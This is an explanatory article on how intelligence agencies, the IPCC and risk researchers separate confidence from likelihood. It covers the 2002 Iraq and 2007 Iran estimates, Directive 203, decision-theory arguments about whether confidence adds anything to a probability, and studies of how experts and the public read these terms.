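| High | Iraq is continuing its banned weapons programs and expanding some of them |
| High | US intelligence is failing to detect parts of these programs |
| High | Iraq has banned chemical and biological weapons and missiles |
| High | Iraq could make a nuclear weapon within a year of acquiring the material |
| Moderate | Iraq has no nuclear weapon yet but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 |
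| Low | When Saddam Hussein would use such weapons |
| Low | Whether he would secretly attack the United States |
| Low | Whether, in desperation, he would share such weapons with al-Qaeda |

The confidence labels apply to different kinds of things. The high-confidence entries are claims, while the low-confidence entries are questions, so "low" describes the agencies' ability to answer them and does not indicate what the answer might be. The moderate entry combines a claim about the present with a forecast that has its own likelihood word. A reader cannot tell whether the agencies were unsure about the claim, the forecast or both.

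The list also fits poorly with the text above it. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical weapons, but they admitted having "little specific information" on the stockpile, which they estimated was probably 100 tons or more. They also wrote that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programs. If "high confidence" had required strong evidence, the agencies would have had to explain how they could have it with so little specific information.

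The State Department's intelligence bureau came closer to separating confidence from likelihood. In a dissent, it wrote that Iraq might be pursuing a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons, but that the evidence was "inadequate to support such a judgment". It therefore refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The IPCC's 2010 rules would have allowed a similar statement.

Members of Congress who relied on the public version did not see the dissent or the list. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared the classified estimate with the version that the CIA released a week before the vote on using force. The public version removed the words "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. In the finding on weapons programs, for example, "We judge that Iraq has continued" became "Iraq has continued". Some other cuts, such as the figure for Iraq's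 chemical stockpile, made the country look less threatening.

US forces found no such weapons after the invasion. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about them. It also faulted analysts for not stating the basis for their most important judgments.

### A legal duty and an explanatory box

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required reviews of whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The act did not define confidence or require analysts to separate it from likelihood, and the "or" suggests that expressing either one might be enough.

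In 2005, the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, began including an explanatory box in them titled "What We Mean When We Say". The version in ODNI's *Iran* (2007), the public summary of an estimate on Iran's nuclear program, ranked likelihood terms from "remote" to "almost certainly" but gave no percentages. Terms such as "might" could mean that the agencies were unable to assess the likelihood. "We cannot rule out" referred to an unlikely event worth mentioning because of its consequences, so the phrase conveyed severity as well as likelihood.

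The box also defined three levels of confidence:

- High confidence generally meant that the information was of high quality, that the nature of the issue allowed a solid judgment, or both. The judgment could still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence meant that the information was plausible and came from credible sources, but was not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level.
- Low confidence meant that the information was questionable or fragmentary, or that the agencies had significant concerns about the sources.

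Agency representatives assigned a level to each key judgment as they reviewed the text line by line. The heads of the collecting agencies also had to submit formal reviews of the sources behind the critical judgments. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes the Iran estimate as the most prominent product of these reforms at the time.

### The Iran estimate, line by line

The table below goes through the eight key judgments, lettered A to H, and shows which measure the agencies attached to each claim.

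| | Claim about Iran | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High | None |
| A | It did so mainly because of international pressure | High | None here |
| A | Its military had been developing weapons under government direction | High | None |
| A | The halt lasted at least several years | High | None |
| A | It had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate | None |
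| A | It is at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high | None |
| A | It has no nuclear weapon | Moderate to high | None |
| A | It is less determined to build one than the agencies had thought | None | Unclear ("suggests") |
| B | It has imported some weapons-usable material | Low | "Probably" |
| B | It has not obtained enough for a weapon | Moderate to high | None |
| B | It has acquired a weapon or enough material abroad, or will | None | "Cannot rule out" |
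| B | It has not produced enough material itself | High | None |
| C | Centrifuges are how it could first produce enough | None | "Probably" |
| C | It still has significant problems running them | Moderate | None |
| C | It could produce enough enriched uranium by late 2009 | Moderate | "Very unlikely" |
| C | It could do so at some point in 2010–2015 | Moderate | "Probably" |
| D | Since the halt, it has done research with civilian and conventional military uses | High | None |
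| E | It is willing to continue the halt indefinitely | Too little intelligence to judge | None |
| E | Threats and incentives could extend the halt | None | "Might" |
| E | Persuading its leaders to give up weapons for good will be difficult | Moderate | "Probably", but only for one reason given |
| F | It would use secret sites to enrich uranium for a weapon | Moderate | "Probably" |
| F | It halted its secret uranium work and had not resumed by mid-2007 | None | "Probably" |
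| G | It will be unable to produce enough plutonium before about 2015 | High | None |
| H | It has the capacity to build weapons eventually if it decides to | High | None |

None of the eight high-confidence claims includes a likelihood word. A reader learns that the evidence for the halt was good, but not whether the agencies thought the halt was 80 or 99 percent likely. Most readers would probably assume it was nearly certain, although the box warned that such judgments could be wrong.

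The agencies stated the claim about international pressure in three ways. They first gave it high confidence. A few lines later they wrote that the program "probably was halted primarily in response to international pressure", and under judgment E they repeated the claim without qualification. The first two versions could both be accurate, since good evidence can support a probability of 75 percent. But nothing in the text shows that the agencies intended this distinction, and they may have been treating the phrases as interchangeable.

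Five of the claims state both confidence and likelihood in one sentence. The claim about late 2009 is the hardest to read. The agencies judged "with moderate confidence" that this was the earliest possible date, "but that this is very unlikely". The moderate confidence might apply to the date as a technical limit, the low probability of meeting it, or both. Under the 2015 directive, an analyst would have to split the sentence and would then probably notice the ambiguity. The analyst could write, "Iran is very unlikely to have enough enriched uranium by late 2009. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because we know little about how well its centrifuges work."

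The claim about imported material also breaks the later rule, but it makes sense. "Low confidence" and "probably" together mean that the agencies thought Iran had more likely than not imported material, but had poor evidence for it. Readers who took "low confidence" to mean that Iran had probably imported nothing would have reversed the judgment.

Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* considers whether the estimate could have used "confidence" in a statistical sense, with "high" meaning a small margin of error around a probability. This doesn't work for judgment G, because the agencies gave no probability that Iran would be unable to produce enough plutonium, and a margin of error needs one.

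The confidence labels did help readers see the weak point in the judgment about the halt. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire weapons program. The agencies might have been right about everything they could observe and still have missed work that continued elsewhere.

Judgments made with high confidence could still change. In 2005 the agencies had assessed "with high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Treverton recounts that a nearly finished draft of the new estimate essentially confirmed this in June 2007, before the agencies had fully evaluated new intelligence from the first half of the year. In the final version, the agencies said they did not know whether Iran currently intended to build such weapons. The main findings of that version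 lasted longer, and senior officials were still repeating them in early 2012.

The first sentence nevertheless caused an uproar, because many people took it to mean that Iran's nuclear activities no longer mattered. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" excluded Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was the main target of US policy. Treverton argues that the agencies should have said this at the top. Better labels for likelihood or confidence would not have helped readers who misunderstood what the judgment was about. The 2015 rule would not have changed the first sentence, since it contains only a confidence level.

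### Complaints from senior readers

The first version of Directive 203, from June 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it. Like the 2004 act, it did not define the levels. Agencies wrote their own guidance, and staff argued on internal blogs about how confidence differed from likelihood. One analyst suggested that the agencies were trying to use one scale for "concepts that require at least two scales". According to Marchio, ODNI staff drafted common standards for expressing uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but these never became policy.

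Senior readers were confused too, especially when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. In response, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in June 2013 that required separate statements for the two. It applied to the National Intelligence Council's products and to material for the President's Daily Brief, a classified summary for the president. Other offices could choose whether to use confidence levels. The separation became the standard for all the agencies in January 2015, as Cardillo had promised.

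The 2015 directive also changed the definition of confidence. Cardillo had described confidence as a degree of conviction that mainly reflected trust in the sources. The directive dropped conviction and added logic and understanding of the topic to sources as grounds for confidence. An analyst with excellent sources and a weak argument could have reported high confidence under Cardillo's definition, which is harder to justify under the directive.

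### Why "moderate" became the default

The new rule did not end the confusion. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released five years later, describes the agencies as still unsure how and when to use confidence levels. As signs of this, it cites a contractor's study, a working group and a series of new guidance notes, the latest from December 2018.

Most agencies had adopted the same three levels of confidence but applied different tests. All of them gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. The same judgment could therefore deserve high confidence at one agency because the sources were good, and moderate confidence at another because the question was hard. A reader who saw only the labels might think the agencies disagreed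 about the evidence.

The paper also describes an apparent default to "moderate" in most products, but it gives no figures, so the size of the problem is unknown. If the default is common, the label gives readers very little information. Analysts have reasons to choose "moderate", since they could be blamed if a "high" confidence judgment is wrong, and readers could ask why they should read a report with "low" confidence.

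A more basic problem, in the authors' view, is that the same factors affect both likelihood and confidence. An analyst who learns that a source is unreliable may lower the estimated probability of the event, the confidence level or both, and the directive gives no guidance on which to change.

The authors put four options to their readers:

- Reinforce the system by writing one clear set of definitions for all the agencies. The authors wanted to test any new guidance first, and to allow for the possibility that it would fail. This option assumes that the idea behind confidence levels is sound, which they doubted.
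- Refine it by rebuilding the concept. Confidence levels have roots in statistics, where formulas connect the data to the result. Intelligence analysts borrowed the labels without the formulas, so they would need a new account of how evidence leads to a level.
- Replace confidence levels with some other way of conveying uncertainty.
- Do nothing.

They did not choose among these options and called for more research on whether confidence levels are useful. They also quoted a suggestion that the agencies work out which subjects allow a useful statement of confidence. The 2015 rules remain in place, so the agencies seem to have stayed closest to the last option.

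### Confidence in other intelligence services

British government analysts and NATO also combine a likelihood scale with confidence ratings of high, moderate and low. The British scale, the probability yardstick, has gaps between its bands. "Likely" covers 55 to 75 percent and "highly likely" begins at 80, so an analyst who arrives at 78 percent has to adjust the estimate down to "likely" or up to "highly likely". NATO's ratings depend mainly on how good the intelligence is and how well it is corroborated, much like those in the US explanatory box.

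*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026), a paper from the methodology lab of Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes a different use for confidence. The analyst starts with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases, and then suggests a different probability based on the details of the case. The confidence level determines how far the final figure may move from the base rate. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the evidence, the analyst's expertise and how predictable the subject is.

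Suppose that 20 percent of comparable governments have fallen within a year, and an analyst who has studied a similar government puts its chances of falling at 60 percent. Under Directive 203, the analyst could report "likely" in one sentence and "low confidence" in the next, leaving the reader to decide how much to discount the 60 percent. With Jackisch's method, the analyst makes that adjustment and reports a single probability, which would be close to 60 percent if confidence is high and near 20 percent if it is low.

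## Does confidence add anything to a probability?

A separate confidence level may be redundant if an assessor can build confidence into a probability, as Jackisch proposes. Many decision theorists think it is redundant for a single choice that somebody has to make now. Confidence matters more when the decision maker can wait or run a test, or expects to face the same hazard again.

For example, suppose two pumps each have a 5 percent chance of failing this year. A failure would cause a loss of 100, and a backup that would prevent the loss costs 8. The old pump is a common model, and long records show that 5 percent of them fail each year. The new pump has a 10 percent chance of having a faulty valve, which would give it a 50 percent chance of failing this year. Otherwise it cannot fail.

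### The case for a single number

The expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the loss. This is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for the old pump and 0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 5 for the new one. Since a backup costs 8, an owner who wants the lowest average cost should not buy one for either pump. The owner's doubt about the valve makes no difference, because the new pump's 5 percent chance of failure already includes it.

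Kyburg (2013) proved in *Higher Order Probabilities* that this holds for any choice and any set of possible rates. Averaging the expected losses under each rate gives the same answer as calculating the expected loss once from the average rate. A clever bettor could take money from anyone whose stated probability differed from that average rate. Kyburg also recalls that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, admitted to feeling surer of some probabilities than of others. Savage thought this feeling was useful only for deciding which probabilities to revise when they contradicted each other.

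*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) applies the same reasoning to the search for bin Laden. An analyst who finds estimates of 40 and 80 percent equally plausible should give a probability of 60 percent. If 80 percent seems twice as credible, the probability should be 67 percent. Any other figure would contradict the analyst's own view of the two estimates. If all values within a range are equally plausible, an adviser's "50 to 70 percent" and "20 to 100 percent" should lead to the same immediate choice, because the midpoint of both is 60 percent.

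President Obama heard figures that included 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent and concluded that the odds were about even. Those four figures average 69 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he gave the low figures too much weight, even though one of the lowest came from a team told to be skeptical. They warn that cautious people lower their estimates for good news and raise them for bad news, so the estimates depend partly on what they fear. A cautious president can still decline a raid at 69 percent, but should apply that caution when weighing the outcomes.

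Kristan Wheaton, who taught intelligence studies at Mercyhurst University, objected to confidence levels on other grounds. The National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released cites him for the charge that these levels "misapply a tool appropriate only for statistics" and suggest a false precision. An analyst with two informants and a satellite photograph cannot calculate a margin of error as a pollster can. In the essay that Saylor Academy reprints, he also objects to judgments that give a confidence level but no likelihood. He cites a student's comparison of 40 years of National Intelligence Estimates with later events, which found that judgments using likelihood words were right about 75 percent of the time and judgments worded as certainties about 50 percent.

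Wheaton did not want to abolish confidence levels, though. Wheaton (2008), in *Part 4 -- Page Five In Detail*, imagines a novice and a veteran who both call an event "likely". After a little more study, the novice might call it anything from "remote" to "virtually certain", while the veteran would probably still say "likely". Wheaton thought that reporting both likelihood and confidence was reasonable and useful, but that the agencies had based confidence on too few factors. Wheaton (2008), in *Analytic Confidence Defined...Finally!*, describes a thesis by his student Josh Peterson, who proposed seven:

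- the reliability of the sources
- how far the sources corroborate each other
- the analyst's expertise
- collaboration between analysts
- the use of a structured method
- the difficulty of the task
- time pressure

Peterson turned these into a scoring sheet but did not have time to test it, so the weights were based on his own reading of the literature.

### What a test is worth

Suppose that, before deciding on the backup, the owner of the pumps can pay for a test that reveals a pump's true failure rate. For the old pump, the test would show 5 percent, which the owner already knows. For the new pump, the test would have a 10 percent chance of finding the faulty valve. The owner would then expect to lose 50 without the backup, and would pay 8 for it. If the valve is sound, the owner pays nothing and loses nothing. The average cost is 0.10 × 8, or 0.8.

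| | Old pump | New pump |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without a test | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost with a test | 5 | 0.8 |
| Most the owner should pay for the test | 0 | 4.2 |

An owner who knew only that each pump had a 5 percent chance of failing could not tell which one to test.

The test's value also depends on the price of the backup. If the backup cost 60, the owner would not buy it even for a pump with a faulty valve, so testing either pump would be worthless. If it cost 4, the owner would buy one for each pump without a test, and testing the new pump would be worth 3.6 because it would usually show that the pump did not need a backup. Low confidence is therefore a reason to investigate only when the result might change a decision.

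The owner would also learn something just by running the pumps for a year, as with tossing the untested coin. If the new pump failed, the owner would know that it has the faulty valve, but a failure of the old pump would add nothing to what the owner already knows about that model.

The difference matters even without new information if the owner has ten pumps of one model. Suppose the ten new pumps either all have the faulty valve or all have a sound one. The owner expects an average of half a failure a year from either model, but the chance of three or more failures is about 1 percent for the old pumps and 9 percent for the new ones. An owner who could survive two failures but not three should worry much more about the new model.

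Kyburg would reply that these are just more probabilities, and he would be right. A complete model of the new pump would include the odds of a faulty valve, and anyone could use it to calculate the value of a test or the risk of three failures. Pearl (2013) argues similarly in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* that if a person can say what a probability depends on, the same model shows how far the probability could move, so nobody needs a special notation for confidence. But most risk reports do not include a complete model, and a reader who gets only one number loses that information. Kyburg accepts that summary probabilities can lose information.

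One must also specify what kind of new information counts. A perfect forecast of whether a pump will fail this year would be worth 4.6 to the owner for either pump, since the owner would need to buy a backup only 5 percent of the time. If such forecasts counted, the owner should have equally low confidence in both pumps' failure probabilities. Pearl excludes information that only reveals the outcome. A hidden bell that rings whenever a coin lands heads would reveal the result to anyone who heard it, but its existence doesn't make people less sure that a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads. In Pearl's account, confidence depends on the underlying conditions that could change the probability, such as whether somebody has loaded the coin or a pump has a faulty valve.

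### Three parts of confidence

In their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to report confidence only as "responsiveness", meaning how far an estimate might shift with new information. They thought the quality of the current evidence should have little influence on a decision. By their 2017 paper, they had added two more parts to this definition because leaders also have to justify what they do.

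| Part of confidence | What it describes | What it helps a leader decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | How little the estimate depends on prior assumptions | Whether they could justify the action |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How far apart informed people's estimates could be | Whether to look into a disagreement or seek consensus first |
| Responsiveness to new information | How far more study might move the estimate | Whether to act now or wait |

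Reliability can matter even when the probability is very high. President Bush decided not to bomb the Syrian reactor after Hayden's low-confidence briefing on it. His policy allowed a preemptive attack only on an imminent threat, and he thought the low confidence would make an attack hard to justify. The range of opinion matters too. For example, most US criminal trials require a unanimous jury verdict to convict.

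Responsiveness also favored waiting in the Syrian case. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and the agencies could still learn more about it. In the bin Laden case, Obama asked for more intelligence in fall 2010. By the following spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and bin Laden might leave during any week of delay. The evidence was still circumstantial and the advisers still disagreed, but there was much less to gain by waiting.

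Friedman and Zeckhauser's 2014 article gives three hypothetical forecasts that analysts could have offered Obama, each with a 70 percent probability that bin Laden is in the compound.

| | What analysts may believe in a month |
|---|---|
| No new information | 60, 70 or 80 percent, all equally likely |
| Some new information | 80 percent (75 in 100), 50 percent (20 in 100) or zero (5 in 100) |
| Possibly decisive information | Still 70 percent (50 in 100), certain that he is there (35 in 100) or certain that he is not (15 in 100) |

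The possible later estimates in each row average 70 percent, as they must if the analysts are consistent. If Obama was willing to order a raid at any probability above 55 percent, waiting could not change his decision in the first case, but it might prevent a mistaken raid in the other two.

People mean more by confidence than responsiveness. Pearl discusses a clinic where 10 percent of patients have stomach cancer. A doctor usually wants to ask a new patient many questions before relying on that figure. If the patient refuses to answer any, the doctor's estimate will stay at 10 percent, but that is no reason to trust it more. The doctor may still have to act on it, because waiting would not help. The estimate would rate highly on responsiveness alone, which is misleading unless the doctor also reports how little evidence supports it.

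Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people treat the three parts of confidence differently. They showed three proposed operations, including a hostage rescue, to 223 mid-career officers and civilian officials studying at the National War College. They randomly varied the probability that the intelligence was right and the description of each part. The probability and all three parts affected the answers, although the effect of reliability on support for action narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants were most willing to delay when analysts thought their estimate could change. Even when analysts expected no change, support for delay was higher if they disagreed (an average of 5.0 on a seven-point scale) than if they mostly agreed (4.3). A decision theorist could object that disagreement is a poor reason to wait if waiting is unlikely to resolve it.

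In the second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three parts of their confidence in each one. They gave all three parts the same rating only 17 percent of the time. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, they tended to report strong evidence and little chance of changing their minds, but also a wide range of reasonable opinion. Readers could not see that pattern from a single rating of "moderate confidence."

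### Wider ranges with greater confidence

In 2018, Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed a way to use confidence levels in calculations. They started from a puzzle in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report about how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC had high confidence that the warming was "likely" to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and medium confidence that it was "very unlikely" (a probability of at most 10 percent) to be more than 6°C.

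The first statement leaves a probability of at most about one-third for everything outside its range, so it implies, with high confidence, that the chance of more than 6°C is no more than about one-third. The IPCC had apparently given the same outcome two confidence levels.

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill attach confidence to the probability range instead of the outcome. The IPCC can have medium confidence that the chance of more than 6°C of warming is between 0 and 10 percent, and high confidence that it is between 0 and 33 percent. Authors can gain confidence by making a less precise claim, just as someone guessing a stranger's age is surer of "30 to 50" than of "38 to 42". The wider range must contain the narrower one, so it would be contradictory to give 0 to 10 percent with high confidence and 20 to 30 percent with medium confidence.

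Hill has also developed a model for making decisions with such ranges, in which higher stakes call for greater confidence. Suppose an engineer has medium confidence that a third pump's chance of failing is 3 to 7 percent, and high confidence that it is 1 to 20 percent. A failure would again cost 100 and the backup 8. If these amounts are in dollars, the owner may accept the medium-confidence range, which puts the expected loss at 7 at most, so the backup is not worth buying. If they are in millions of dollars, the owner may insist on high confidence. The expected loss could then be as much as 20, and an owner who guards against the worst case would buy the backup. *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability and Decision* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) examines how IPCC findings could inform a decision model.

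In this model, confidence can change an immediate choice, contrary to the single-number argument. Friedman and Zeckhauser would ask the engineer for one probability. Taking the midpoint of each range would not settle the choice, because the midpoints are 5 percent for the narrow range and 10.5 percent for the wide one, and the backup is worth buying only above 8 percent. The engineer would have to say how plausible each value is, and may not know enough to do so. But an owner who always plans for the worst value in a wide range will, on average, spend too much on backups. The result also depends heavily on the range chosen, and the proposal has no formula for how wide a "high confidence" range should be.

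### Aven's strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, wants assessors to rate the knowledge behind every probability. In his view, a probability is only a tool for expressing uncertainty, and it always depends on background knowledge that may be wrong. The old pump's 5 percent, for example, assumes that the factory has not changed its materials. In *Climate change risk* (2020), Aven criticizes the IPCC for failing to integrate probabilities with judgments about how strong the supporting knowledge is.

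Slides that Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment published, BfR's *representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, list what a rating of this kind should consider:

- how reasonable the assumptions are
- how much reliable data there is
- whether experts from different schools of thought agree
- how well people understand the processes involved
- how thoroughly anyone has examined the knowledge itself

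In one version of the scheme, assessors rate knowledge as weak, moderate or strong, and "strong" requires good marks on every criterion. The slides also include questions about whether the assessors have tried to strengthen weak knowledge and have studied what would happen if an assumption failed. A speaker on a University of Stavanger (2025) podcast gives an example of the resulting assessment, in which the likelihood of a deadly event is below 1 percent and the knowledge behind that figure is strong.

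A strength-of-knowledge label may help people who would otherwise refuse to give a probability. According to Askeland, Flage and Aven (2017), many security experts avoid probabilities because they think nobody can determine meaningful ones. But those experts still need some idea of likelihood to decide which threats to address first. With the label, they could give a rough figure without appearing to claim that it is well founded.

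Supporters of a single number would say the owner should include the chance of a bad assumption in the probability, as with the new pump's valve. This works when somebody has thought of the problem and can put odds on it. Aven's rating can also flag an estimate that rests on assumptions nobody has checked. But it is less useful for calculation, because an owner who hears "5 percent, weak knowledge" has reason to ask about a test but cannot work out that the test is worth 4.2. The label also doesn't show whether the true rate is more likely to be above or below 5 percent.

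### Can an event be "almost certain" with low confidence?

The National Intelligence University's paper describes probability and confidence as "separate but not separable". According to the paper, an analyst can forecast with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia, but should not pair "almost certainly" with low confidence.

The numbers alone do not rule the statement out. An analyst might see a 90 percent chance that Sylvania's order to invade is final and a 10 percent chance that its generals are still evenly split. The probability of an invasion is then 95 percent, but one intercepted phone call could cut it to 50. The new pump likewise has a 95 percent chance of running all year, with a 10 percent chance that an inspection would reduce this to 50. Its owner could sensibly say, "The pump almost certainly won't fail, but we have low confidence in this because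 nobody has checked the valve."

The Sylvania statement sounds wrong mainly because invasions are rare. An analyst normally needs strong evidence, such as tanks massing at the border, to become almost certain that one will happen tomorrow, and an analyst with strong evidence has no reason to report low confidence. But because countries rarely invade their neighbors, somebody who has never studied Sylvania could say that it almost certainly will *not* invade tomorrow, and reasonably report low confidence. The doctor who dismisses a rare disease without testing for it is in the same position. Background knowledge can occasionally support a probability near 100 percent too, as it did for Hayden's reactor.

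Low confidence can matter even more when the probability is very small. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that would cost 1 million, and prevention costs 100. The expected loss is 10, so prevention is not worthwhile. But if the accident probability comes from a 1 percent chance of a design flaw that would raise the risk to 1 in 1,000, finding the flaw would raise the expected loss to 1,000, and prevention would then save a net 900. A test for the flaw would therefore be worth 9, nearly the whole original expected loss, although it could raise the accident probability by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

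Some combinations of a tiny probability and low confidence are incoherent. Suppose an engineer calculates a risk of one in a million, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the engineer's figure. Reporting "one in a million, with low confidence" would understate the risk, and the engineer should raise the number instead. Low confidence can accompany a very small probability only if the probability allows for the possible error.

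Standard likelihood words make this hard to check. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) complain that "remote" could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. Directive 203 has no term for the risk at the chemical plant because its lowest band starts at 1 percent. If an analyst writes "remote" and adds "low confidence" in the next sentence, the reader doesn't know which of these odds the analyst is unsure about.

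## Do authors and readers keep the two apart?

Many people don't keep confidence and likelihood apart, even when they use the terms in their job. IPCC authors, intelligence analysts and members of the public tend to read a probability differently when the confidence level beside it changes. Percentages next to the likelihood words help readers interpret likelihood, but don't seem to help them interpret confidence. There is some evidence that readers use confidence levels better when the text explains where the doubt comes from.

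### How IPCC authors read their own terms

In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed experts who were working on the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report and its special reports (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). The survey link drew 346 people. They could skip questions, and nearly half did not give their discipline.

Physical scientists were more likely than social scientists to say they knew the 2010 guidance note well (87 versus 64 percent) and followed it always or very frequently (81 versus 53 percent). Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so their percentages are rough. One respondent complained that authors who study choices, values and behavior were being "shoehorned" into the confidence terms.

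The researchers then showed the experts seven combinations of evidence and agreement and asked what confidence level each one deserved. In line with the note, the experts gave higher levels when evidence and agreement were stronger, though evidence counted for slightly more. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors following the note should report only those two ratings, without a confidence level. But only 12 percent of the experts chose "I would not use a confidence statement" for this combination. This may be partly because the note's diagram shows confidence rising across all nine combinations, including this one.

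Another task tested likelihood and confidence together. Each expert saw "likely" and "very unlikely", paired with either "high confidence" or "medium confidence", and gave the lowest and highest probability that each pair conveyed. They did this once for the bare phrases and once for sentences from IPCC reports. In the note, "likely" means 66 to 100 percent and "very unlikely" means 0 to 10 percent, whatever the confidence level. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if the expert's whole range fell inside the note's range.

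| Phrase | Accurate answers |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

With "medium confidence", both ends of the experts' ranges moved toward 50 percent, and the ranges widened by about 3 percentage points. Experts who worked in several disciplines did better than those who named only one, 29 percent of whom got none of the eight items right.

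The scoring was strict, giving no credit to someone who read "likely" as 60 to 80 percent. The experts' answers may also have been defensible, since an author with only medium confidence that a probability is at least 66 percent might reasonably allow for 55. But then the meaning of "likely" would depend on the confidence label next to it, and the note gives it only one meaning. The problem also arises outside surveys, because the Fifth Assessment Report attached both "likely" and "medium confidence" to its sea level ranges.

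The concepts themselves are part of the problem. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, Likely, or Both?*, counted the terms in three special reports and interviewed the reports' authors. According to Kause and colleagues' summary of the interviews, some authors considered confidence and likelihood interchangeable, while others regarded confidence as a judgment about the quality of a likelihood estimate. One surveyed expert had given up on both scales and rated only evidence and agreement, and did not believe these could be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

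### What the public makes of "very likely"

Far more research covers how readers interpret likelihood words on their own. Budescu and his colleagues ran the largest study, which he summarizes for the IPCC in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). They collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey.

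One group saw the official percentages in the IPCC's translation table alongside the sentences, and the other saw them within each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below shows how many of their estimates agreed with the official meaning.

| Term | Percentages in a separate table | Percentages in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
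| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Random mistakes would produce some of this shift, because a person who misreads a term that means "at least 90 percent" has much more room to err downward than upward. But random mistakes alone would not explain why more than four in five readings of "very likely" fell outside its range when the table was available.

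On average, the share of correct estimates rose from 27 percent to 40 percent when the numbers were in the sentence. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item from an American food and environment outlet, reported these as shares of people who understood the language, not shares of estimates. It also described the 27 percent group as not having the numbers, though that group could have looked them up.

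Putting the numbers in the sentence also narrowed the spread of answers and made people in different countries agree more, but 60 percent of the estimates still fell outside the official ranges. Someone who answers "75" right after reading "greater than 90%" may have been careless or may not believe the IPCC, but has not misunderstood the word "likely". Better wording cannot do much about disbelief. According to FERN, one of the researchers told reporters that people let their opinions color their perceptions.

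Budescu also wants to change the official percentages. His team asked the American participants what the four terms meant to them in daily life, and used the answers to set new boundaries. About 40 percent of the Australian and British estimates fell within these boundaries, compared with 26 percent under the IPCC's. The public's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much broader than the official ones. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, recommend the same method for both fields and point out that institutions have tested only a few of their vocabularies on readers.

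This solution would make "very likely" easier to understand but less informative, because the term would cover everything that ordinary readers use it for. Budescu would limit the loss of information by printing a range each time and letting authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for example "likely (65%–75%)" where the default is 60%–85%.

The American intelligence scale has had similar results. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people online the terms from Directive 203 and compared four ways of presenting the official percentages. Putting the percentages in brackets after the term worked best. However, their measure counted any unused part of the official band as disagreement, so a reader who answered "10 to 15" for a band of 5 to 20 percent lost marks despite having understood the term. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with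 numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, reanalyzed the answers with a more forgiving measure, partly so that defenders of the current scale could not dismiss the experiment for this reason. They still concluded that the scale does not produce the shared understanding that national security requires.

Some groups of readers do better. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* (2015) compared six ways to present uncertainty, and participants mostly placed the IPCC's terms in roughly the right part of the scale. Several also asked for the numbers to appear beside the words. The article cites earlier work showing that people assign higher probabilities to a term when the outcome is severe, so severity as well as confidence can affect how people interpret likelihood words.

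### Low confidence read as lower probability

Only a few experiments test how readers interpret a confidence level placed next to a likelihood. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two, with 481 and 624 participants. The first included 41 intelligence analysts.

If readers kept confidence and likelihood apart, a change in confidence would mainly affect the width of the range they have in mind. For example, an analyst might write that a dock strike is "likely". If the analyst has high confidence, a reader might picture a probability between 65 and 75 percent. If the analyst has low confidence, the reader should picture something like 50 to 90 percent, still centered on 70. Irwin and Mandel found that analysts and nonanalysts both made the mistake of letting the confidence terms shift their estimate more than the width of their range.

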